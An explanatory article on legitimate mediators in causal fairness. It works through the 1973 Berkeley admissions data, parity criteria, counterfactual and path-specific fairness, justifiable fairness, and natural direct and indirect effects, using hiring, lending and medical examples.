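# Legitimate mediators in causal fairness: when a group difference that runs through another variable is justified

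## What is a mediating variable, and why does it matter for fairness?

Causal fairness is a field of research in statistics, computer science and law that studies why groups fare differently and which of the reasons count as discrimination. A person's sex or race can affect an outcome in more than one way. An employer may reject women because they are women, or may reject more women because fewer of them hold a certificate that the job requires. The hiring gap can be equally large in both cases, but in the second, sex affects hiring through a third variable, whether the applicant holds the certificate. Researchers call a variable a mediator when the group characteristic influences it and it in turn influences the outcome.

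Medicine has many such cases. *BaBE* (2023), a paper on explanatory variables that nobody can observe directly, takes a decision about medical care as one of its examples. The decision ought to rest on the patient's true state of health, and in the example Black patients are on average in worse health, for socio-economic reasons. A hospital that goes by health alone will therefore treat the two groups at different rates. (The hospital also has to judge health from some indicator, which race may affect separately.)

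Hiring is the standard example outside medicine. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) observes that employers sued over hiring must show that sex does not directly influence their decisions. The lawsuits do not target the effect of sex on applicants' qualifications, or the effect of qualifications on who gets the job. Researchers still divide the problem this way, and most of the field's tools come from Pearl's work.

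Some mediators, such as health and qualifications, look like good reasons for a decision, while others look much worse. Most of the argument in the field is about which mediators are good reasons.

### The terms and the graph

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables the analyst assumes to influence which others directly. A path is a chain of arrows leading from the protected attribute to the outcome, the prediction or the decision. In the hiring case the pieces are these:

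| Term | In hiring | In the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Protected attribute (A): a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which rules restrict unequal treatment | the applicant's sex | where the paths start |
| Mediator (M): a variable that A influences and that in turn influences the outcome or the decision | qualifications | A → M → Y |
| Confounder (Z): a variable that A does not cause, but that goes along with A and influences the outcome | age, if the men who apply happen to be older | A ↔ Z → Y |
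| Outcome (Y): what actually happens | performance in the job | M → Y |
| Prediction (Ŷ): an estimate of Y from recorded variables | a screening program's score | M → Ŷ |
| Decision (D): what the institution does | the job offer | Ŷ → D |
| Proxy: a variable correlated with A that stands in for it and that, in the analyst's judgment, should not affect the decision | first name | A → first name → Ŷ |

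The double-headed arrow stands for an association that comes from shared background causes, with neither variable causing the other.

Qualifications and first name occupy the same position in the causal graph because A points into each, and each points into the prediction. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) initially define a proxy as just a variable downstream of A that the analyst chooses to label a proxy, and they treat acceptable mediators the same way. The analyst has to judge which label applies, since the arrows don't determine it.

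Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, stress that an analyst who draws an arrow from sex to the employer's decision (A → D) claims only that the decision might depend on sex, which leaves the question to be settled with data. Leaving the arrow out is a stronger claim, because it assumes that the employer takes no account of sex once the other variables in the graph are held fixed.

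Intervening on a variable M, written do(M = m), means setting it to m regardless of what would normally determine its value. In the graph, the analyst deletes every arrow that points into M, fixes M at m and leaves the rest unchanged. This differs from observing people who already have M = m. For example, applicants who earned a certificate may be unusually diligent, and diligence may also help them at work. Giving everyone a certificate would not make them more diligent, so the performance of those who earned one is a poor guide to how others would perform if they were given one.

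### Berkeley, 1973

Nearly every paper in the field uses the example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In the autumn of 1973, its graduate division handled 12,763 applications to 101 departments. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) gives admission rates of about 44.2% for the 8,442 men and 34.6% for the 4,321 women. An associate dean feared a lawsuit, and the university asked the statistician Peter Bickel to look into the gap. The refsmmat report's *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) found, after a search for the court's opinion, that nobody sued, contrary to what many textbooks say.

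Bickel and two colleagues published their analysis in 1975. Each department made its own admissions decisions, so they compared men and women department by department, and the gap largely disappeared. The six largest departments show how:

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| 2 | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
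| 3 | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| 4 | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| 5 | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| 6 | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |

Together, these six departments admitted 44.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women, according to *Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues* (2015). This 14-point gap is wider than the gap in the university as a whole. Yet four of the six departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. The overall gap arose because about half of the men, but only 7% of the women, applied to departments 1 and 2, which admitted over 60% of their applicants. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

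One way to remove department choice from the comparison is to give both sexes the same mix of departments. In *Statistics*, Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) weighted each department's admission rates for men and for women by its total number of applicants. The weighted averages were 39% for men and 43% for women.

In Pearl's causal reading of the case, sex is A, department is M and admission is D, with the arrows A → M, M → D and A → D. A charge of discrimination by the committees concerns the direct effect, which is the effect of changing A while the mediator keeps the value it would have had without the change. In Pearl's thought experiment, which Bhadane and colleagues quote, all the women keep their choice of department and change only the sex they state on the application form. A different entry on a form cannot alter anyone's upbringing or interests, so any change in admissions would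 have to come through A → D. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, describe a variant with two interventions that tests one department at a time. It has everyone apply to mathematics, then compares the decisions when everyone reports "male" with those when everyone reports "female".

(What A stands for is slippery. At Berkeley the thing to change is an entry on a form. In a diet study, where sex affects initial weight and initial weight affects final weight, Pearl, in *Lord's Paradox*, suggests that readers who are uneasy about gender as a cause think of hormones.)

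On this reading, the department figures show little discrimination by the committees, but only if department choice is an acceptable mediator, which is a moral question, and if comparing men and women within a department isolates the direct effect. The statistician William Kruskal objected to the comparison early on because an unrecorded factor could influence both where people apply and whether they get in. His example was the applicant's state of residence, but technical skill could also be such a factor. If women were discouraged from engineering, perhaps only the best prepared applied. The women applying to engineering would then be stronger than the men, and equal admission rates would mean that the committee was holding the women to a higher standard.

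Bhadane and colleagues worked out what the data can establish once such a hidden factor is possible. If there is no direct effect of sex, the data must satisfy, for every department m,

Σ_d max_a P(M = m, D = d | A = a) ≤ 1.

The inequality adds two shares for each department m. The first is the share of all male applicants or of all female applicants, whichever is larger, who applied to department m and were admitted. The second is the corresponding share for rejection. The six-department figures satisfy the inequality in all one million draws from the estimated distribution. This does not show that the committees were unbiased, since a biased process can also satisfy the inequality, and the paper concludes that these data cannot settle whether admissions at Berkeley were fair.

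Because the applicants were spread over six departments, the test could not have detected any discrimination in these data. The left-hand side of the inequality can never exceed the share of men who applied to a given department plus the share of women who did, and that sum is highest in department 3, at 0.44. The data would therefore have passed the test even if every department had admitted all of the men and none of the women. Any conclusion about Berkeley has to rely on assumptions about who applied where and why.

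### Three parity formulas

Much of the work on fair prediction avoids causal assumptions and compares rates instead. Three of its criteria differ only in what they hold equal before comparing the groups. With A = 0 and A = 1 for the two groups, and Ŷ = 1 for a favourable prediction, they are:

- Statistical parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)
- Equalized odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1
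- Parity conditional on M: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, M = m) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, M = m), for every m

A decision D can be tested for statistical parity or for parity conditional on M. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (2017) treats all such criteria as one family whose members differ in what they condition on. Statistical parity conditions on nothing, and equalized odds conditions on the true outcome.

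Under statistical parity every difference is a violation, wherever it comes from. A small model that Plečko and Bareinboim built around Berkeley makes this concrete. Let A = 1 for men, and let M = 1 for a science department and 0 for the arts. An applicant chooses science with probability 0.5 + λA, and the university admits an applicant with probability 0.1 + αA + βM. The gap between men and women is then

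P(D = 1 | A = 1) − P(D = 1 | A = 0) = α + λβ.

Here α is the direct preference for men, and λβ is the part of the gap that comes from the choice of department. If α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, the gap is 14 points even though the committee ignores sex. If α = 0.14 and λ = 0, the gap is also 14 points, but all of it is favouritism. In both cases 59% of men and 45% of women are admitted, so both violate statistical parity by the same amount. Where the whole gap comes from department choice, the committee could achieve parity by admitting only 60% of the men who apply to science, against 80% of the women, and leaving the arts at 10% for both. Men and women would then both have an overall admission rate of 45%, but the science departments would be rejecting some men because of their sex.

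Equalized odds is more permissive. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) designed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* to let the prediction depend on A, but only through the true outcome Y. A perfect predictor always passes, and if one group repays its loans more often, the predictions may reflect that difference. This is reassuring if Y is a fair record, but if Y is a prejudiced supervisor's rating, a predictor can reproduce the prejudice and still pass.

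Parity conditional on M does tell the two versions of the Berkeley model apart. It holds when the gap comes from department choice, and it fails under favouritism, where science departments admit 94% of men and 80% of women. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, restate the real case in these terms: a strong disparity overall, which disappears after conditioning on department. (Not quite everywhere. Department 1 is 20 points out, in favour of its few female applicants.)

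Parity conditional on M permits too much. Any decision rule that uses only M satisfies it automatically, because two people with the same M get the same decision whatever their group. An employer who demands a pointless diploma, knowing that few members of one group have it, passes if M is the diploma, and an employer who rejects everyone with certain surnames passes if M is the surname. The formula works equally well with a good M and a bad one, so someone has to choose M. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that the criterion gives a decision maker a tool to game the system, and recommends leaving that choice to domain experts or legal officers.

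Hardt and colleagues constructed two scenarios that seem socially different but produce exactly the same joint distribution of attribute, features, outcome and prediction. Kilbertus and colleagues used these scenarios to prove that no criterion computed from that distribution can determine, in general, whether there is a path from A to the prediction that no acceptable mediator blocks. More data of the same kind would therefore not help, and distinguishing such scenarios requires a causal graph.

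### Grouping the variables

Drawing a full graph for a real dataset is hard, because the analyst has to take a position on every pair of variables. Plečko and Bareinboim offer a template, the standard fairness model, that asks for less. The analyst sorts the variables into four groups: the protected attribute A, the confounders Z, the mediators M and the outcome Y. The arrows between the groups are always the same:

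- A → Y
- A → M → Y
- Z → M and Z → Y
- A ↔ Z

We need not specify how the variables within Z or within M affect one another. For Berkeley, Z is empty and M contains only the department. A fuller example is COMPAS, a tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, have used to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. Here A is race, Z contains sex and age, and M contains juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge. The tool classed non-white people as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white people. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, split a gap of this kind into a direct part along A → Y, an indirect part through M, and a spurious part that comes from the association between A and Z.

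The template assumes that no hidden common causes link its groups of variables, other than those linking A and Z, so it rules out the problem Kruskal worried about. The way a dataset was collected can also make the template wrong. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) examines a popular law-school example in which race and sex influence college grades and an admission test score, and these influence the first-year grade. The records cover only people who got into law school. If society steers women away from law, the women in the records are unusually determined, so sex is associated with determination in the data even if it is not in the wider population, and the graph has no link between the two.

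Sorting the variables also takes judgment. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder, which by their definition is a variable that A does not influence. But where race affects which neighbourhoods a family can live in, zip code is a mediator. Reclassifying it moves its share of the gap from the spurious part to the indirect part, even though the data are unchanged. If a lender uses zip codes to avoid Black borrowers, most people would call zip code a proxy.

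## How is a legitimate path defined?

Researchers have proposed several definitions of a legitimate path. They disagree about whether to label variables or whole paths, and about what to do with a variable that nobody has labelled. One hiring example is enough to show the differences. It extends a graph that Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, use for many of the definitions they review, in which an applicant's sex influences education and hobbies. If sex also influences work experience, it can reach a screening program's score Ŷ along five paths:

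- A → Ŷ, if the program reads the applicant's sex off the form
- A → M → Ŷ, where M is education
- A → H → Ŷ, where H is hobbies, such as playing for a women's chess team
- A → X → Ŷ, where X is work experience, because more women than men interrupt their careers to raise children
- A → M → X → Ŷ, because graduates find relevant work sooner

Suppose everyone accepts education as a reason for hiring and regards hobbies as a proxy for sex. Work experience is harder to classify. It makes people better at the job, but men and women differ in experience partly because of who looks after the children.

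### Counterfactual fairness

The strictest definition makes no exceptions. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction counterfactually fair if each person would have received the same one as a member of another group. In symbols, with V for everything on record about a person other than A,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | V = v, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | V = v, A = a)

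for every y and every other group a′. Here U stands for background factors that A does not influence, such as diligence, and Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) is the prediction that a person with those background factors would get if A were a′. Computing it takes three steps. The analyst infers the person's U from the record, changes A to a′, and then works out again everything that lies downstream of A. For a female applicant, that means estimating what education, hobbies and work experience she would have had as a man, and scoring those.

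All five paths are suspect under this definition, including the one through education. The simplest way to comply is to use only variables that A does not influence. None of the recorded variables in the hiring graph qualifies, so the program would have to use estimates of U.

Counterfactual fairness is strict enough to rule out the Berkeley admissions even when the committees ignore sex. In that version of the model, 70% of men and 50% of women choose science, and science admits 80% of its applicants while the arts admit 10%. If nobody who would choose science as a woman would choose the arts as a man, then 40% of the women in the arts would have chosen science had they been men. A woman who applied to the arts had a 10% chance of admission, but as a man she would have had a 38% chance.

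Hiding A from the program does not guarantee counterfactual fairness, and it can even get in the way. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers (U) have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a linear version, with R for owning a red car, R = αA + βU and Y = γU. An insurer that predicts Y from R alone will overcharge that race. If it uses both R and A, the best linear prediction is

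Ŷ = (γ/β)·R − (αγ/β)·A = γU,

and race drops out. The insurer has to know a customer's race in order to subtract its influence on the choice of car.

In a supplement, Kusner and colleagues judge the Berkeley gap acceptable if applicants control their choice of course. They also offer a path-dependent version of their definition, in which the analyst must specify which variables to accept, and those variables keep their values when A changes.

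### The sceptic and the benevolent observer

Kilbertus and colleagues let the analyst label some variables and describe two defaults for the rest. The sceptic forbids every path from A to the prediction that does not run through a legitimate mediator. (Their term is "resolving variable", for a variable that A influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory.) A variable V, which can be the prediction or one of its inputs, exhibits unresolved discrimination if V is not a legitimate mediator and at least one directed path from A to V does not run through one. If education is the only legitimate mediator in the hiring graph, work experience exhibits unresolved discrimination because of the arrow A → X, and so does any score that uses it.

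A sceptic who accepts no mediators as legitimate forbids every directed path from the protected attribute to the score, which gives a causal counterpart of statistical parity. If the sceptic accepts only the true outcome Y as a legitimate mediator, the rule is a causal counterpart of equalized odds. Neither causal rule is equivalent to its statistical counterpart. For example, if the men who apply happen to be older than the women, a score based on age violates statistical parity even though no directed path leads from sex to the score.

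The benevolent observer allows every path unless it passes through a proxy. A variable V exhibits potential proxy discrimination if V is not itself a proxy and at least one directed path from A to V runs through one. It is only "potential" because a program can read a proxy and still cancel out its influence. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore add a test of the prediction itself, which exhibits no proxy discrimination if

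P(Ŷ | do(H = h)) = P(Ŷ | do(H = h′)) for all values h and h′ of the proxy.

In the hiring case, giving every applicant the same hobby would have to produce the same distribution of scores, whichever hobby it was.

| Path | Counterfactual fairness | Sceptic | Benevolent observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → Ŷ | forbids | forbids | allows, unless recorded sex is a proxy |
| A → education → Ŷ | forbids | allows | allows |
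| A → education → experience → Ŷ | forbids | allows | allows |
| A → experience → Ŷ | forbids | forbids | allows |
| A → hobbies → Ŷ | forbids | forbids | forbids |

(The first row looks odd for a fairness criterion. But a program never observes sex itself, only a name, a photograph or an entry on a form, and an analyst can label all of these proxies.)

The two defaults lead to different results when a variable such as work experience has been labelled neither a legitimate mediator nor a proxy. Under the sceptic's default, the employer has to argue that experience is a legitimate mediator, whereas under the benevolent observer's, the rejected applicant has to show that it is a proxy. In a dataset with hundreds of variables, most will never be labelled, so the choice of default may matter more than any single label.

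Neither default is always stricter. Suppose some applicants took up rowing at university, which adds the path A → M → H → Ŷ. The sceptic allows this path because it passes through education (M), but the benevolent observer forbids it because it also passes through a hobby (H).

Newer papers also have to choose which paths to treat as legitimate. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) by default removes every directed effect of A on the generated outcomes, but lets users keep selected paths as business-necessity exceptions. *PopResume* (2026), which audits AI résumé screeners, divides the mediators into job-relevant qualifications and demographic proxies such as names and addresses, and measures the effect through each group separately.

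### Why the program may need to know A

The sceptic's rule is hard to satisfy if the program cannot see A. Kilbertus and colleagues show this with a linear model, which fits the hiring graph if we leave hobbies aside:

M = α_M·A + N_M

X = α_X·A + β·M + N_X

Ŷ = λ_M·M + λ_X·X

N_M and N_X stand for everything else that influences education and work experience, and they are independent of A. The employer chooses the weights λ_M and λ_X.

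To find the part of the score that sex influences illegitimately, the analyst intervenes on education. Each applicant gets a value η, drawn at random from the actual distribution of education regardless of sex. This cuts the arrow A → M, so any influence of sex that remains must have bypassed education. Substituting gives

Ŷ = (λ_M + λ_X·β)·η + λ_X·α_X·A + λ_X·N_X.

Only the middle term contains A. Since α_X is not zero, the employer can remove that term only by setting λ_X = 0, which means ignoring work experience. That also closes the path A → M → X → Ŷ, which the sceptic allows. The greater loss in this example is N_X, the part of experience unrelated to sex or education, because the program can still use education directly but can get N_X only through X.

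Now add a term λ_A·A to the score. After the same intervention, the coefficient of A is λ_A + λ_X·α_X, which vanishes if λ_A = −λ_X·α_X. The score becomes

Ŷ = λ_M·M + λ_X·(X − α_X·A).

The program subtracts the direct influence of sex on experience and keeps the rest. For example, let A = 1 for men and 0 for women, and suppose that men have three more years of experience than equally educated women (α_X = 3). If each year is worth two points, then λ_A = −6. A man with ten years gets 20 − 6 = 14 points for experience, and a woman with seven years also gets 14. A woman with the same education and eight years gets 16, because she has worked longer than women with her education typically have. A program that doesn't take sex as an input can't determine whether eight years is a lot for a woman or rather little for a man.

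This is the same correction as the insurer's, where the weight on race was −α times the weight on red cars. But it makes the program explicitly give different scores to a man and a woman with identical records. For an employer who may not use sex at all, the only remaining option is to ignore work experience.

### Labelling paths instead of variables

Kilbertus and colleagues concede that a fuller treatment would judge every path separately, but they consider this tedious in practice. Their concern is reasonable, because ten mediators can create 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths from A to Ŷ. This happens when the mediators stand in a fixed order, A influences all of them, each influences all the later ones, and A and every mediator feed into the prediction.

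Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, label each path as fair or unfair. They call a decision fair if the person would have received the same decision had A been different along the unfair paths only, keeping its actual value along the fair ones. This permits combinations that a list of legitimate mediators cannot express. For example, an employer may want to reward education (M) but not the rowing (H) that some people took up at university, which means allowing A → M → Ŷ and forbidding A → M → H → Ŷ. Any list of legitimate mediators that allows the first path contains education, so it also allows the second.

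Chiappa and Gillam also object that Kilbertus and colleagues discard too much information. Let H measure how technical an applicant's hobbies are, with H = α_H·A + N_H. To pass the do(H) test, the program must cancel everything H contributes, including N_H, which has nothing to do with sex. Chiappa and Gillam would estimate N_H from the applicant's record and replace H with H − α_H·A, so that an applicant with unusually technical hobbies still gets credit for them. If the only problem with using hobbies is that sex influences them, this correction is enough, but if employers shouldn't consider hobbies at all, the program should cancel everything H contributes.

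### Holding the legitimate variables fixed

Chiappa and Gillam's definition needs counterfactuals, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person with a different sex. Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Capuchin*, want a definition that an analyst can test with data, so they use only interventions on whole groups. The user lists the admissible variables, and every other variable counts as inadmissible, which is the sceptic's default. For a set K of variables, a prediction is K-fair if

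P(Ŷ = y | do(A = 0), do(K = k)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = 1), do(K = k))

for every y and k. It is justifiably fair if it is K-fair for every set K that contains all the admissible variables.

In the hiring graph, the analyst fixes education and checks whether sex still affects the score, then repeats the check with education and hobbies fixed, with education and experience fixed, and with all three fixed. The extra checks are needed because effects can cancel. A program might mark women down for their experience and up for their hobbies by the same amount, and fixing either one reveals the effect of the other.

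Salimi and colleagues prove that a prediction is justifiably fair if every directed path from the protected attribute A to the prediction contains an admissible variable. Makhlouf and colleagues note that justifiable fairness typically coincides with the absence of unresolved discrimination. *CausalPre* (2025) and *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) both use justifiable fairness to clean training data.

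Fixing a variable by intervention can give a different answer from comparing people who already share its value. Salimi and colleagues construct a college with two departments that admit all qualified applicants and no others. Half of the men and half of the women are qualified. Department 1 admits 100% of its male applicants and 80% of its female applicants, and department 2 admits 44% and 20%. Both look biased against women, although neither considers sex. The gaps arise from who applies to each department. Women split evenly between the two, but only a tenth of the men apply to department 1, and all of those are qualified. If everyone had to apply to department 1, it would admit half of the men and half of the women. The college is therefore justifiably fair, even though it fails parity conditional on department. Here an unrecorded factor makes fair committees look biased, which is the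 reverse of Kruskal's worry about Berkeley.

A definition that compares groups can miss unfairness to individuals. One of Salimi and colleagues' own examples amounts to a committee that tosses a coin for each applicant, admitting men on heads and women on tails. Men and women both have a 50% chance of admission, so the procedure satisfies the definition when the coin is not among the recorded variables. Yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their sex had been different. Counterfactual fairness also compares probabilities, so it does not detect this either.

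Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, do catch it. They have in mind a regulator who certifies a bank's lending software and can run it on any input, so there is no need to settle for probabilities. The software is fair if, for each applicant, changing the sensitive variables never changes the decision while the allowed variables keep the values they have for that applicant. The bank asks for a variable such as salary to count as allowed, and the regulator decides. (Salimi and colleagues leave this choice to the user, and *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) refers to the requirements of the application domain.)

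Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, allowing one more variable can make a fair system unfair. In their example, women have low salaries and low impulsivity, and men have high salaries and high impulsivity. The bank approves every small loan, and it approves a large loan if the applicant has a high salary or low impulsivity. Everyone gets a loan, so with no allowed variables the system is fair. Now suppose the regulator allows salary. For a woman who wants a large loan, the test is to change her sex while keeping her salary low. Her impulsivity then goes up and the bank turns her down, so the system is unfair. This can't happen under justifiable fairness, because adding admissible variables only reduces the number of tests. With no admissible variables, the analyst has to test every set K, including salary alone, so the bank would already count as unfair.

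Chockler and Halpern also point out that a proxy need not be downstream of A in the bank's software, although Kilbertus and colleagues assume that it is. For example, a bank might learn from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Religion influences this in the world, but in the software the holidays are a separate input, so changing the applicant's recorded religion does not change them. The regulator therefore also needs to check statistically that the inputs that are not allowed reveal almost nothing about the sensitive variables, either alone or beyond what the allowed inputs reveal.

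Even an allowed variable can encode a protected attribute. For example, a bank could convert salaries into an internal currency and set the last digit to 0 for men and 1 for women. It could then base its decisions entirely on sex while using only the converted salaries.

### Two graphs, one dataset

An auditor with an agreed list of legitimate mediators still needs the causal graph, because unresolved discrimination is not always detectable from the data alone. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 1 for both the best possible predictor and the best predictor that satisfies equalized odds.

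The proof for the best possible predictor consists of two graphs that generate the same data. A and Y each take the values −1 and 1, with both values of A equally likely. The two features, X₁ and X₂, are numerical, and X₁ is a legitimate mediator. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability.

In the first graph, A influences X₁, and X₁ influences Y:

- X₁ follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on A + 1 with probability σ(2A) and on A − 1 otherwise
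- Y = 1 with probability σ(2X₁)
- X₂ = X₁ − A

The best predictor needs only X₁, so Ŷ = X₁. A influences Ŷ through a legitimate mediator, so the sceptic does not object.

In the second graph, A influences Y directly, and the features come afterwards:

- Y = 1 with probability σ(2A)
- X₂ follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on Y
- X₁ = A + X₂

Given A and X₂, the probability that Y = 1 is σ(2(A + X₂)), so the best predictor is Ŷ = A + X₂. This predictor uses A directly, and the path A → Ŷ contains no legitimate mediator.

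But X₁ equals A + X₂ in both graphs, so everyone's score equals their X₁ in both. All the other probabilities also match. For example, Y = 1 for 88% of people with A = 1 and 12% of people with A = −1 in both datasets. Only an intervention distinguishes the two predictors. If A changes from −1 to 1 while X₁ and X₂ are held fixed, the score rises by 2 in the second graph and doesn't change in the first.

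The two graphs fit the same data only because of a coincidence. In the second graph an arrow runs from A to Y, but the two are independent once X₁ is known. If X₁ were 1.1·A + X₂, that independence would disappear, and the data would no longer fit the first graph. Statisticians often assume that such coincidences do not occur. Under this assumption, called faithfulness, data can sometimes distinguish the two graphs. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that violations of faithfulness arise naturally when people design predictors. For example, the weight λ_A = −λ_X·α_X is chosen so that two influences of sex cancel exactly.

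The second graph also shows a weakness in the sceptic's rule. Suppose the employer rewrites the program so that it reads X₁ instead of adding A and X₂. Every applicant gets the same score as before, but every path from A to the score now runs through a mediator accepted as legitimate, so the sceptic no longer has an objection. The employer has done much the same as the bank that hides sex in the last digit of the salary. The mistake was to accept X₁ as legitimate, because in the second graph it has no influence on the outcome and is just X₂ with the applicant's sex added.

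## How much of a group difference runs through the mediator?

An auditor who has labelled the paths will also want to know how much of the gap runs along each. In the small Berkeley model, the direct part, α, and the part from department choice, λβ, added up to the gap because applying to science raised the chance of admission by the same amount for men and women. But many mediators affect the outcome more in one group than in the other, and then "the share due to the mediator" can have more than one value.

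### Nested counterfactuals

Y(a) is the outcome a person would have if A were a, and M(a) is the value the mediator would then take. Measuring direct and indirect effects requires combining them into Y(a, M(a′)), the outcome the person would have if A were a but the mediator took the value it would have if A were a′. Researchers call this a nested counterfactual because one counterfactual is inside another.

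In hiring, the decision D replaces Y. Let A = 0 for women and 1 for men. For a female applicant, D(1, M(0)) is the decision she would get if the employer took her for a man and she kept the qualifications she has as a woman. Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, find this counterfactual in a 1996 ruling by a US appeals court, which asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". Nabi and Shpitser take "everything else" to mean the characteristics she has under her actual sex.

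They also give a medical example in which someone could produce the combination. Cigarettes deliver smoke, which causes lung cancer, and nicotine, which affects health in other ways. A person wearing a nicotine patch gets the nicotine a smoker would get, without the smoke. If A is smoking and M is lung cancer, the patch produces Y(1, M(0)).

With E for the average over the population, Pearl defines three effects of changing A from 0 to 1:

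- Total effect: TE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]
- Natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)]
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0)]

The natural direct effect is how much the outcome would change if A changed but each person's mediator kept its original value. The natural indirect effect is how much the outcome would change if A stayed the same but each person's mediator took the value it would have had if A had changed.

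A controlled direct effect, E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)], instead fixes the mediator at the same value m for everyone. In Pearl's example, a drug works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when given the drug. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because that effect is defined with aspirin held at its untreated level, which is none. If the doctor fixes the aspirin at one tablet, the drug does have a controlled direct effect. There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding variables fixed cannot remove the direct effect of A on Y.

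### A marker in two groups

Suppose that a high-risk marker, say a protein in the blood, is more common in one group than in another, and that it also does more harm there. The numbers are invented:

| | Carry the marker | Risk without it | Risk with it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 20% | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| Group 1 | 50% | 12% | 40% | 26% |

The overall risks are weighted averages: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14% in group 0, and 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 40% = 26% in group 1. The gap is 12 points. Assume for now that there is no confounding, so that the whole gap is the effect of A. (Some researchers doubt that group membership can be a cause at all, but the calculation also makes sense as a question about what would happen if the marker were more or less common.)

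Each nested counterfactual combines one group's risks with the other group's marker rate. With group 1's risks and group 0's marker rate, the average risk is 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 40% = 17.6%. With group 0's risks and group 1's marker rate, it is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%.

| | Marker rate of group 0 (20%) | Marker rate of group 1 (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of group 0 | 14% | 20% |
| Risks of group 1 | 17.6% | 26% |

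The natural direct effect of moving from group 0 to group 1 is 17.6 − 14 = 3.6 points. This is the average of two controlled effects, 2 points for people without the marker and 10 points for carriers, weighted by the share of each type of person in group 0. The natural indirect effect is 20 − 14 = 6 points. The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 9.6 points, which leaves 2.4 points of the gap unexplained.

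We can get from 14% to 26% in the table in two ways. If the marker rate changes first, it adds 6 points and the other influences then add another 6. If the other influences change first, they add 3.6 points and the marker rate then adds 8.4. So the marker accounts for 50% of the gap if everything else stays as in group 0, and for 70% if everything else is already as in group 1. The marker's two contributions differ by the missing 2.4 points, which appear only when the marker rate and the other influences both change. Carrying the marker raises the risk by 20 points in group 0 and by 28 points in group 1, and the marker rates differ by 30 points, so this part of the gap is 0.3 × (28 − 20) = 2.4 points.

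In general the total effect equals the direct effect of the change minus the indirect effect of the reverse change:

TE(0→1) = NDE(0→1) − NIE(1→0)

Here, moving group 1 to group 0's marker rate changes its risk by 17.6 − 26 = −8.4 points, and 3.6 − (−8.4) = 12. The equation also holds with "direct" and "indirect" swapped, which gives 6 − (−6) = 12.

Papers use the name "natural indirect effect" for different quantities. Under Pearl's definition, it is 6 points in this example. Nabi and Shpitser define it as E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M(0))], which is 8.4 points, so that the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total. In *The Mediation Formula*, Pearl (2011) objects that the two effects then no longer describe the same change under the same conditions. Comparing audits therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

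### Fifty per cent or seventy?

Pearl interprets NIE/TE, here 50%, as the extent to which the path through the mediator was sufficient for the effect, and 1 − NDE/TE, here 70%, as the extent to which it was necessary.

The two can be much further apart. Pearl imagines a trial of a drug that stimulates an enzyme:

| | Have the enzyme | Cured without it | Cured with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 40% | 20% | 30% |
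| Treated | 75% | 40% | 80% |

The drug raises the cure rate by 46 points, from 24% to 70%. The natural direct effect is 32 points and the natural indirect effect is 3.5 points. On its own, stimulating the enzyme would produce less than 8% of the benefit, but about 30% of the benefit would disappear if the drug stopped stimulating it. The 8% figure is the relevant one for a company that wants to sell a different enzyme stimulant.

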